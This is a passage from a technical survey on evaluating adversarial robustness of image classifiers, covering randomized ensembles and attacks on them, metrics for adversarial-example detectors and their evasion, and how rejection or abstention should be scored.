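3. Keep the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise, then move to the next network.
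4. Repeat over many rounds, keeping the image within the budget.

In the two-pixel example, ARC first brightens pixel A and fools f₁, which is already the best a committed attacker can do. The table shows robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

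| Data and network | Single adversarially trained network | BAT pair, averaged gradients | BAT pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under ARC, each pair does worse than the single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the best way to use a BAT pair is to ignore the second network.

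### Search errors and differences of definition

Both 61.10% and 40.71% estimate the expected accuracy on an image that the attacker fixes before the draw. The estimate fell because the first attack searched badly, not because the definition of success changed. A rough calculation would have exposed the problem without ARC. The pair used its first network for about 90% of queries, so an attacker who ignored the second network and ran the standard attack on the first would leave accuracy of at most 0.9 × 45.66% + 10% ≈ 51%, about ten points below the claimed 61.10%.

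Knowing the draw would hardly have helped the attacker here. The second network has almost no robustness, so an attacker who knew the draw would reduce robust accuracy to about 0.9 × 45.66% ≈ 41%. ARC reached about the same figure without seeing the draw, because it found single images that fooled both networks.

Another ensemble in the same study consists of three ResNet-20 networks trained with DVERGE, a method meant to give the networks different weaknesses. Each network correctly labels about 87% of the images built to fool the others, but none of the images built to fool itself. When the defense picks among them with equal probability, the averaged attack leaves 43.36% accuracy and ARC leaves 14.88%. An attacker who sees the draw first would leave roughly zero. The 28-point gap between the averaged attack and ARC is a search error. The remaining 15 points or so reflect a difference in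 how attack success is defined, and whether they should count toward the defense's accuracy depends on whether the attacker can see the draw.

Attackers can also err by tuning an image to random draws that the defense then doesn't use. When Xie and colleagues tested their resizing defense, their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images the network had originally labelled correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to its small fixed set of arrangements.

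ARC can also fail, as Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) point out in *Lattice Climber Attack*. Because it attacks the networks one by one, it can miss a small region of images that fool several at once. If the budget in the two-pixel example rises from 6 to 7.2, the attacker can brighten both pixels by 5. The averaged attack, which brightens both pixels together, now finds an image that fools both networks. The basic version of ARC starts by brightening pixel A, then shifts most of the change to pixel B, and ends with an image that fools only f₂.

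Their experiment with two linear classifiers shows the same trade-off. As they varied the angle between the classifiers, each attack beat the other over part of the range. Their alternative attack keeps a pool of networks that one image already fools. It tries adding each remaining network in turn, and keeps the network only if it can find an image that fools the enlarged pool. In their experiments, it was better than the earlier attacks at fooling several networks at once.

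The same paper proves that finding the best committed image is NP-hard, even for mixtures of linear classifiers with two labels, so no efficient attack is guaranteed to find it unless P = NP. The robust accuracy reported for a randomized ensemble is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, even when the evaluator knows every network and every probability.

### When a secret coin flip helps

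Some ensembles gain from randomness against an attacker who must choose the input before the random draw. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives the exact condition for two networks. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under attack, and let q be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network but not both with the same perturbation. Mixing the networks helps if and only if q is larger than |η₁ − η₂|. The best mixture then uses each network with probability 1/2 and has an error rate under attack of (η₁ + η₂ − q)/2. Otherwise the defender should use only the network with the lower error rate under attack.

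With error rates of 50% and 60%, for example, q has to exceed 10%. If q is 20%, the coin lowers the error rate to 45%. The condition explains why BAT's mixture of about 90 to 10 could not have been the unique best choice. It also explains why pairing a robust network with a very weak one is a poor strategy, since their error rates differ so much.

Mixing M equally robust networks can divide the error rate by at most M. Real ensembles reduce it far less, because a perturbation that fools one network often fools the others.

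The same paper introduces BARRE, which trains each new network on images that fool the current ensemble. On CIFAR-10, four ResNet-18 networks trained this way reached 52.13% under ARC, against 48.72% for one network. Four networks trained independently from different random starting points reached 51.43%, so most of the gain came from having several robust networks to choose from. A deterministic ensemble that averaged the outputs of four networks scored 52.15% but needed four network runs per image instead of one, so the main benefit of randomizing here was less computation.

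### Can a deterministic classifier do as well?

Pinot and colleagues also proved a theorem often summarised as showing that a randomized classifier can beat any deterministic one. It assumes that there are only two labels, that the attacker doesn't randomize, and that the attacker incurs a penalty. In the simplest version, a successful attack is worth 1 and altering an image carries a penalty λ between 0 and 1. Starting from any deterministic classifier h₁, they find the best attack on it, then the best classifier h₂ against that attack. Using h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise gives a strictly lower risk than h₁ alone when α is greater than both λ and 1 − λ. Risk here means the attacker's success minus the penalty.

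This argument requires a penalty λ for altering an image. An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than λ, so a rational attacker doesn't attempt it. The usual measure of robust accuracy doesn't penalize an attacker for altering images within the budget.

Without a penalty, the 2023 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues reaches the opposite conclusion for two labels. For every randomized classifier, some deterministic one is at least as robust against a committed attacker. Suppose f₁ and f₂ from the two-pixel example can only answer "penguin" or "chihuahua". A deterministic rule that answers "chihuahua" only if both networks do always labels the penguin correctly, because no image within the budget fools both. A rule that answers "chihuahua" if either network does always fails under attack. Choosing between the networks by coin flip gives 50%, the average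 of the two rules.

On chihuahua photographs the two rules swap roles, but the coin flip's accuracy is still the average of theirs. So over a whole test set, the better rule is at least as accurate as the coin flip.

The general proof replaces the two rules with thresholds. If a randomized classifier answers "chihuahua" with probability h(x), a deterministic one can answer "chihuahua" whenever h(x) is above some fixed number. To attack a penguin photograph, the attacker looks for the image that raises h the most. That image is the best choice against every threshold, so learning the threshold in advance wouldn't help. The matching penny gap between thresholds is therefore zero, and the best threshold does at least as well as the average over thresholds.

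A deterministic classifier that matches a randomized one may be more complicated than the networks it replaces. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a four-point example in which no linear classifier has an error rate under attack below 1/3, while a coin flip between two linear classifiers achieves 1/4. The deterministic rule that matches the coin flip is not linear and must run both classifiers. For defenses that add random noise to the input, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general way to remove the randomness while keeping the original classifier's performance.

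With three or more labels, the guarantee fails. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, arrange five images from five different classes in a ring, so that each pair of neighbours shares an altered image within the attack budget of both. A deterministic classifier gives each shared image only one label, so it can't be robust on two neighbours and protects at most two of the five images, or 40%. A randomized classifier can split its answers on each shared image evenly between the two neighbours' labels, so it is right 50% of the time on each of the five. Two labels can't produce this ring, because neighbours must have different labels and five is an odd number.

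With enough classes, the advantage can come arbitrarily close to 50 percentage points. The theorem covers every possible classifier, including ones that no training method would find, but only for data consisting of finitely many points. It also requires some points with different labels to lie within 2ε of each other. If none do, some deterministic classifier is perfectly robust and randomness can't improve on it. The budgets used for photographs are meant to be too small for any image to pass for both a penguin and a chihuahua, so we can infer little about CIFAR-10 from these examples. BARRE gained a few percentage points there because of the limits of the networks researchers can train.

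## If a detector flags the input, has the attack failed?

Under the usual rule, an attack fails if the detector flags the input. It succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the altered image and the detector does not flag it. If the detector rejects the altered penguin photograph, labeling it a chihuahua does no harm.

Most detectors compute a suspicion score g(x) for each image and flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold t. Let f be the underlying classifier, which always returns a label. The joint success rate of the strongest possible attack on n test images is

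$$J_{\varepsilon}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x':\,d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')\neq y_i\ \text{and}\ g(x')\le t\big]$$

An attack succeeds only if the same altered image both fools the classifier and gets past the detector.

A joint success rate means nothing on its own, because a detector that flags every image brings it down to zero. Readers also need the false rejection rate, which is the share of m unaltered images uⱼ that the detector flags at the same threshold:

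$$R(t)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[g(u_j)>t\big]$$

Suppose an attack gets wrong labels on 80 of 100 images. A detector that rejects 5% of unaltered images flags 30 of the 80, so the attack succeeds on 50% of the images. A detector that rejects half of all unaltered images flags 70 of the 80, so the attack succeeds on only 10%. This doesn't show that the second detector is better, because both results could come from one detector at two thresholds. Even rejecting half of all images at random would stop about 40 of the 80.

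Strict thresholds cause many false alarms because most images in ordinary use are harmless. If a service receives 10,000 photographs a day and 10 of them are attacks, a 5% false rejection rate means about 500 false alarms a day, and a 50% rate means about 5,000. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) therefore uses a threshold that at most 5% of the legitimate images in its calibration data exceeded, instead of the threshold with the highest overall accuracy.

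### What the area under the curve leaves out

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate, the share of altered images it flags, against its false rejection rate at every threshold. The example above gives two points on the curve, 37.5% detection at 5% false rejection and 87.5% at 50%. Random rejection gives a diagonal line.

Many papers reduce the curve to the area under it (AUC), which equals the probability that a random altered image gets a higher suspicion score than a random unaltered one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC weights all false rejection rates equally, so half of the range it averages over consists of rates at which the detector rejects more than half of all unaltered images.

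Two detectors with the same area can therefore flag very different shares of altered images at the same false rejection rate. Suppose detector A scores 60% of altered images above every unaltered image and scores the other 40% no differently from unaltered ones. Detector B scores every altered image above 80% of unaltered images but below the remaining 20%. Both have an area of 0.8. At a 5% false rejection rate, A flags 62% of the altered images and B flags none.

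*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports a similar result for a detector that uses a second network to check the classifier's answer. The system rejects the image if the second network gives that answer a low probability. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the detector had an area of 80.80% against an ℓ∞ attack aimed at both networks, and flagged 41.73% of altered images at 5% false rejection. Against an ℓ2 attack of a kind it was not trained on, the area was still 71.51%, but the detector flagged only 2.37% of altered images, fewer than the 5% that random rejection would have caught.

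Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false rejection rate, and preferably the whole curve. A detector's accuracy is even less informative than the area under that curve. They point out that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful if it never flags a natural image, but worthless if it catches attacks by flagging many natural images too.

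*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that both get their chosen label and evade the detector when it is set to reject N% of unaltered images. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that the attack got its chosen label on 94% of images and none were flagged, or that it did so on every image and 6% were flagged. The paper reports SR@5 because many earlier papers used 5%, and SR@50 as an extreme case in which the detector would halve the classifier's accuracy.

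### Why the attack has to aim at both conditions

An attack optimised only for a wrong label may produce an image that the detector easily flags. Minimising only the suspicion score gives no incentive to change the label, since the original photograph usually passes the detector already.

Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one network. For a ten-class problem, they added an eleventh class, "adversarial", whose score exceeds the other ten exactly when the detector flags the image. If an ordinary attack makes the merged network output one of the original ten classes other than the correct one, it has both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

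Other attackers minimise the classifier's loss for the target label plus λ times the detector's score. If λ is too large, the search may push the detector's score far below the threshold while the label stays correct. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses its limited budget on a condition it has already met. The best λ may also change during the search, so a single value may not work throughout.

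The selective attack drops the weight that balances the classifier's loss against the detector's. Each step follows only the detector's gradient if the classifier already gives the target label, and only the classifier's gradient otherwise. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so one step can undo the last. The orthogonal version of the attack removes from each step the component along the other gradient, so the step has little effect on the other loss.

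They tried these attacks on four published detectors:

- Honeypot plants weaknesses in the network that attacks tend to find, then looks for traces of them.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second classifier on the network's internal activity.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the network with a twin that processes a transformed version of the image.
- A steganalysis detector looks for disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels, as tools for finding hidden messages do.

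The table gives results for the better of the two attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255). The steganalysis results are for ImageNet and use only the orthogonal attack. The other results are for CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Attack success in the original paper | SR@5 | SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44.1% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 76.6% |
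| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 54% |

If an attack fooled the classifier every time, rejecting half of all images at random would cut its success rate to 50%. Three of the four detectors did worse than that at a 50% false rejection rate, because the attack had made its images look less suspicious than ordinary photographs. The steganalysis result is weaker evidence against the published defense, since Bryniarski and colleagues replaced that detector's final stage with a small neural network.

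The figures still depend heavily on the attack. The orthogonal attack did better than the selective attack against the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, but against Dense Layer Analysis it reached an SR@5 of only 37.4%, compared with 83% for the selective attack. An evaluator who ran only the orthogonal attack would have concluded that Dense Layer Analysis stops most attacks.

### Testing on old adversarial examples

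The easiest way to score a detector is to generate adversarial examples once against the classifier alone and count how many the detector flags. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that this can be misleading. They tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three kinds of attacker: one that didn't know the detector existed, one that knew everything about it, and one that knew its design but not its trained parameters.

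They set no fixed budget for their attacks. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce the chosen wrong label without triggering the detector, and compared it with the change needed to fool the classifier alone. A useful detector should force the attacker to make much larger changes.

One of the ten detectors retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5% of images made by a strong attack on the original network and correctly labeled half of the rest, so under 1% both evaded detection and were misclassified. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker who knew only the design trained a copy on a separate half of the data and attacked that copy, which worked 98% of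 the time.

Another detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks on CIFAR-10. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from a stronger attack, also not designed to evade the detector, and flagged 28% of unaltered images. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector defeated the detector completely.

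On MNIST, old examples can also look detectable for reasons that have little to do with attacks. One detector relied on adversarial digits having unusual values in certain statistical components of the image. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in MNIST but which the attacks happened to change. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

The hardest detector to beat was a randomized one that runs the network 30 times with random parts switched off and flags the image if the outputs disagree too much. The eleven-class trick failed here because gradient search couldn't follow its badly behaved objective, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner then drew several fixed versions of the network and searched for an image that all of them would give the same wrong label. Such an image is misclassified and also avoids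 detection because the outputs agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes were about five times larger than usual, but people still couldn't see them.

Five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Six fell well short of their designers' claims even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Some later researchers cited Carlini and Wagner's paper to justify testing only against such an attacker. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues record that he and Wagner regret not making clear that this test served only to show how weak some detectors were.

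### Counting only images that fooled the bare classifier

Feature squeezing detects adversarial images by comparing the network's output on an image with its output on several kinds of simplified copy. For each copy, Xu and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, which gives a score from 0 to 2. They flag the image if its highest score exceeds a threshold, which is 1.1402 for CIFAR-10.

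Xu and colleagues tested the detector on images from eleven existing attacks, none designed to evade it. Among images that had fooled the original network, it detected 98.15% on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet. It flagged only 20% to 25% of failed attack images, which they left out of both the headline detection rates and the area under the curve because it isn't clear what a detector should do with them. The false rejection rate on fresh images was 4.93% for CIFAR-10 but 8.33% for ImageNet, above the 5% target.

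Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since a correctly classified image doesn't help the attacker, but it raises the detection rate. In a comparison at 0.40% false rejection on MNIST, feature squeezing caught 69.08% of all attack images and 78.75% of the successful ones. To calculate joint success from the 78.75% figure, the reader also needs to know how often the attack fooled the classifier.

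The headline figure also pools all the attacks, while a real attacker would use the one that works best. The fast gradient sign method, an old single-step attack, fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 85% of images. The detector caught only 20.8% of those, compared with about 85% of successful attacks in the pooled figure. Joint success is therefore roughly 0.85 × 0.792 ≈ 67%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the detector did badly here because older attacks make larger changes, and squeezing is best at removing small ones.

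Selecting only images that fooled the bare classifier causes another problem when the defense replaces that classifier. Carlini and Wagner, for example, attacked a retrained eleven-class network, and this selection would miss any image that fools only the new network. It would also miss images designed to both fool the classifier and avoid the detector, unless the evaluator generated them first.

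Xu and colleagues did run an attack with both aims, though only on MNIST. With no limit on the size of the change, it succeeded on 68% of images, and many of the results were hard to recognise as digits. They then cut each change down to at most 0.3 of the brightness range, and success fell to 1%. The attack had searched without that limit, and trimming its large changes afterwards could easily spoil them, so the 1% is weak evidence of what an attacker who respected the limit from the start could do. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks readily bypass the detector with little visible distortion.

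### Separate scores for the classifier and the detector

Some evaluations report the rates of wrong labels and flags separately, which isn't enough to work out joint success. Suppose an attack gets wrong labels on 80 of 100 images and the detector flags 30 of the 100. Joint success is 50% if all 30 flagged images have wrong labels, but 70% if 20 of them have correct labels.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that depends on a secret key. The paper reports that the detector flagged 96.00% to 97.07% of altered images, with an "end-to-end accuracy" of 93.9% to 94.8%. The second figure counts an altered image as a success if it is flagged and an unaltered image as a success if it is accepted and correctly labelled, so it depends on the mix of the two in the test. In a separate test, the detection rate fell to 55.17%, close to chance, when the attacker knew the whole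 key.

Mixing clean and adversarial images can also make false alarms look rare. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the false rejection rate at 2% and tests on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. One of its measures is precision, the share of flagged images that are adversarial. At that false rejection rate, a detector that caught 90% of attacks would have a precision of about 98% in such a test, but about 4% if only one image in 1,000 were adversarial.

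Other recent evaluations measure only detection. For adversarial images, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports areas under the curve from 0.880 to 0.982 on four standard attacks. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three warning signs from an existing ImageNet classifier into one suspicion score. In its main comparison, it has a higher average area under the curve than 15 rival methods, but the attacks ignore the detector. *NeuroTrace* (2026) uses a stricter measure, detection at 1% false rejection, but its combined detector trains on examples from every attack in the test, so the paper acknowledges that the result can't show that the detector works on new attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on one attack and tests it on four others, then separately tests it against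 an attack that takes the detector into account.

*USAD* (2026) tests whether a batch of images, typically 50, contains adversarial examples. Its score is the share of adversarial batches it detects at a 5% false alarm rate. Joint success for single images doesn't apply directly, because a flag on a batch doesn't identify which image to reject.

### Recent evaluations that count both conditions

*Shapes are not enough* (2026), which tests classifiers for particle physics data, uses the joint rule, which counts every flagged input as a failed attack, regardless of the consequences of refusing it in use. The attack success rate under this rule was 5% to 8%, but the altered inputs came from attacks on other training runs, so the attacks didn't take the detector being tested into account.

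Vashagh and Razavi-Far run a separate attack against each detector they compare. They keep only the images that fooled the classifier and report the share that the detector accepts, which is 57.23% for their own detector on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack. Leaving out failures hardly matters here because the attacks fooled the classifier at least 96.4% of the time, so joint success must lie between about 55% and 57%. The four simpler detectors they tested accepted at least 98% of the images that fooled the classifier.

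In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) point out that papers on detectors often don't report how the whole system performs at a chosen threshold. They test their own detector against adaptive attacks and at low false rejection rates. They also give a method for choosing a threshold that, under stated assumptions, guarantees a minimum accuracy for the whole system.

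## Should a refusal to answer ever count against the defense?

Suppose a defense under attack classifies 40 of 100 images correctly, misclassifies 25 and rejects the other 35. If rejections count as successes, its robust accuracy is 75%. If they count as errors, it is 40%. If the evaluator scores only the images that were not rejected, it is 40 out of 65, or about 62%.

The 40% is only an upper bound, and possibly a very loose one. The attack searched for wrong labels that the defense would accept. It failed on 40 images, but it didn't try to get those images refused. An attacker who benefits from refusals would try, and might succeed on all 40, which would lower the score to 0%. The 62% has the same weakness. If the attacker turned 30 of the 40 correct answers into refusals, accuracy on answered images would fall to 10 out of 35, or 29%, while free rejection would still give 75%.

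### The case for free rejection

Laidlaw and Feizi argue in *Playing it Safe* (2019) that a system under attack can often stay safe without finding the right answer, as long as it detects its own uncertainty. A diagnostic program can request further tests, and a self-driving car can come to a controlled stop.

One approach scores a classifier on two errors. The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier mislabels or refuses. The adversarial error is the same joint success rate that evaluators use for detectors, so refusing an altered image does not count as an error. The total score is the natural error plus λ times the adversarial error, where the weight λ is larger for applications in which wrong labels do more harm.

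Their simplest defense starts from an adversarially trained network and rejects any input within a distance γ* of a point where the network's label changes. Nobody can compute the distance to the nearest such point exactly for a large network, so the defense runs its own attack on each incoming image, with a budget of γ*, and rejects the image if the attack changes its label.

Widening this band raises the natural error and lowers the adversarial error. An image's margin is its distance from the nearest label change, with a minus sign if the network mislabels the image. Let F(m) be the share of unaltered images with a margin below m. The natural error is then F(γ*). An attacker with budget ε can lower the margin by at most ε and has to push it below −γ* to get a wrong label accepted, so the adversarial error is at most F(ε − γ*). Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial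 Classification via Abstaining*, prove for two-class problems that a trade-off of this kind exists however the designer chooses which inputs to reject.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with the weighted score worked out for two values of λ.

| Defense | Natural error | Adversarial error | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 22.9% | 50.9% | 48.4 | 124.7 |
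| γ* = 4/255 | 37.1% | 29.2% | 51.7 | 95.5 |
| γ* = 8/255 | 50.3% | 11.7% | 56.2 | 73.7 |
| Reject everything | 100% | 0% | 100 | 100 |

Lower scores are better. The order of the three real defenses reverses between the last two columns, and at λ = 2, rejecting every image gets a lower score than the network that never rejects.

The adversarial error is also misleading when read alone. With γ* = 8/255 it is only 11.7%, which looks like 88.3% robust accuracy, but the defense correctly labels just 49.7% of unaltered photographs and refuses 47.7%. Under Tramèr's version of free rejection, which requires a correct label on the unaltered image, the defense can't score above 49.7%.

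Laidlaw and Feizi also trained networks with "abstain" as an extra class, using a loss that is low whenever the correct class and the abstain class together get most of the probability. One such network labelled 64.4% of unaltered images correctly and had an adversarial error of 28.2%, slightly better on both measures than the band of 4/255. The 28.2% combines six attacks, the strongest of which reached 22.3% alone. They attacked the band with only one method, so its true adversarial error may be higher than reported.

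### Refusing attacks the defender didn't train for

Adversarial training teaches a network to be confident everywhere within the budget, and its robustness tends to collapse against larger or different changes. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, teach the network to become unsure instead, then reject low-confidence inputs. Their method, CCAT, trains on images altered by δ and sets the network's target probability for the correct class, out of K classes, to

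$$w(\delta)+\frac{1-w(\delta)}{K},\qquad w(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{10}$$

The target is 1 for the true class when the image is unaltered, and 1/K for every class when the change is as large as the budget. The hope is that the network will remain unsure about changes beyond the budget.

The experiments on confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) used a confidence threshold that rejects at most 1% of correctly classified unaltered images. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the networks were trained only on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03 and then attacked with ℓ2 changes of up to 2. The attack caused errors that were not rejected on 29.0% of images with CCAT, compared with 99.4% for an adversarially trained network that could also reject low-confidence inputs. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 52.2% and 98.4%. This is good evidence that the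 ability to reject attacked inputs can generalise to new kinds of attack even when the ability to classify them correctly doesn't.

Against the ℓ∞ perturbations used in training, CCAT had a lower error than that network on SVHN (39.1% vs. 56.0%) but a higher error on CIFAR-10 (68.4% vs. 62.7%).

CCAT was also harder to attack well. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total on the SVHN network. The best single run produced errors on 23.6% of images, compared with 39.1% for all runs combined. For the adversarially trained network, one run reached 52.1%, compared with 56.0% combined. An evaluator with little compute would therefore overrate the network that refuses.

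### What a free refusal hides

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that refusals often have drawbacks, as when a car's classifier rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign and a person has to step in.

On MNIST's handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, CCAT rejected 1.82% of unaltered digits and scored 75.50% under free rejection, both respectable figures. But an attacker who wanted to shut the system down could trigger a refusal on 99.30% of the digits by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, about 5 of the 255 brightness steps.

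This is unsurprising given CCAT's training target. Stutz and colleagues trained on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. At that budget, the target probability for the correct class is about 0.55 when a digit is altered by 0.02. It falls to 0.12 when the digit is altered by 0.1, barely above the 0.10 of a random guess, so the network learns to refuse digits that anybody could read.

The 99.30% comes from changes that an attacker searched for, so it doesn't measure how often the network refuses digits with random noise. Stutz and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 photographs with ordinary blur, noise and compression. Among the images that passed the confidence threshold, they report an average error of 8.5% for CCAT and 12.3% for normal training. A network could lower this error by refusing the blurred photographs, and the number it refused would matter to a driver relying on it in fog.

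### Scores that leave the refusals out

Stutz and colleagues do not use plain accuracy on answered images. Write c(x′) for the network's confidence and τ for the threshold. Their thresholded robust error is

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{i}\;\max_{d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon,\;c(x')\ge\tau}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')\neq y_i\big]}{\sum_{i}\;\max_{d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[c(x')\ge\tau\big]}$$

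Here f(x′) is the network's label before any rejection. The numerator counts the images for which at least one altered version gets a wrong label and passes the threshold. The denominator counts the images for which at least one version, altered or not, passes.

An image drops out of the denominator only if the defense rejects every version of it within the budget, so the denominator often makes little difference. In the opening example, if the defense accepts all 100 images before the attack, the denominator is 100 and the error is 25%, the same as under free rejection. Tramèr's rule would count a dropped image as a failure, because the defense refused the unaltered version too. If the defense rejected every version of 10 of the 100 images, the thresholded error would be 25 out of 90, or 28%, while Tramèr's rule would give 35%.

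*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy on the accepted inputs, with a threshold that rejects at most 5% of correctly classified examples. For an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a threshold on confidence raised accuracy from 82.67% to 87.39% on unaltered images and from 53.58% to 57.23% under an ℓ∞ attack.

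If the threshold rejects exactly 5% of the correctly labelled unaltered images, the 87.39% implies that it rejects about 10% of all unaltered images, since 0.95 × 82.67 / 87.39 ≈ 0.90. The 57.23% doesn't determine what share of altered images it rejects. A network with that accuracy that answers on 90 of 100 altered images gets about 52 right and 38 wrong, while one that answers on 50 gets about 29 right and 21 wrong. Counting only wrong answers as errors would favour the second network, and counting refusals as errors too would favour the first, though both are equally accurate on the images they answer.

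Pang and colleagues also argue that a defense shouldn't refuse every altered image. Many detectors try to do so, which made sense when nearly every altered image fooled the network. But adversarially trained networks label more than half of altered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so rejecting all of them throws away right answers. A metric that never counts refusals against the defense doesn't penalise this.

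Their alternative is to reject the images that the network gets wrong. The ideal signal would be the probability the network gives to the true label. If the highest class probability is above 1/2, the true label's probability is above 1/2 when the network is right and below 1/2 when it is wrong, because the probabilities sum to 1. A threshold on the true label's probability would have raised accuracy under attack to 88.75%.

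The true label isn't available in deployment, so they train a small extra network to estimate this probability. They prove that the separation survives if the estimate is accurate enough and the classifier is confident enough. With an error parameter of 0.5, for example, the confidence has to exceed 2/3. The guarantee applies only to inputs where the estimate is that accurate, and an attacker will look for inputs where it isn't.

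### A fixed price for each refusal

An evaluator can avoid choosing between free refusals and refusals as errors by giving each one a price c between 0 and 1. A correct label then costs 0, a wrong label 1 and a refusal c. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, apply this loss to the worst input within the budget:

$$L_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x':\,d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')\notin\{y_i,\bot\}\big]+c\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=\bot\big]\Big)$$

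The attacker causes a wrong label if possible and a refusal otherwise. Setting the refusal penalty c to 1 counts every refusal as an error. If c = 0, no refusal counts against the defense, even on unaltered images, so the evaluator needs a separate requirement for those images.

Suppose the attacker in the opening example can get a wrong label accepted on exactly 25 images, and that c = 0.3. The attack found 35 refusals without searching for them, so the loss is at least 25% + 0.3 × 35% = 35.5%. If the attacker can also force refusals on the remaining 40 images, the loss is 47.5%.

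With a fixed penalty c for each refusal, a classifier that never answers has a loss of exactly c. At c = 0.3, its loss on altered images is 30%, lower than the loss of about 33% for the best CIFAR-10 network on the 2021 leaderboard, which has 66.56% robust accuracy and no option to reject. Few people would choose the classifier that never answers, so a score based on altered images alone isn't enough. Averaging in the loss on unaltered images would fix the comparison, since the classifier that never answers also has a loss of 0.3 on each of those.

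### A price that falls with the size of the change

Chen and colleagues make the price of a refusal depend on how much the attacker changed the image. Refusing an unaltered image costs 1, and the price never rises as the change grows. They use two kinds of price, where r is the size of the change:

$$\ell_{\text{step}}(r)=\mathbf{1}\big[r\le\alpha_0\varepsilon\big]\qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(r)=\Big(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{t}$$

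Under the step penalty, refusing an input counts as an error if the input was changed by less than a fraction α₀ of the budget, and isn't penalized if the change was larger. Under the ramp penalty, the penalty for refusing falls smoothly to zero as the change approaches the full budget, and it falls faster for larger t.

The total loss is easy to compute one image at a time. If the attacker can get a wrong label accepted, the loss is 1. Otherwise, it is the penalty for refusing the nearest version that the defense refuses, since that penalty is the largest. Suppose the nearest refusal is halfway to the edge of the budget. The loss is then 0 under a step penalty with α₀ = 0.1, 0.25 under a ramp with t = 2, and about 0.06 under a ramp with t = 4.

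Users who disagree about the price can still share one evaluation. For each fraction α between 0 and 1, the evaluator measures

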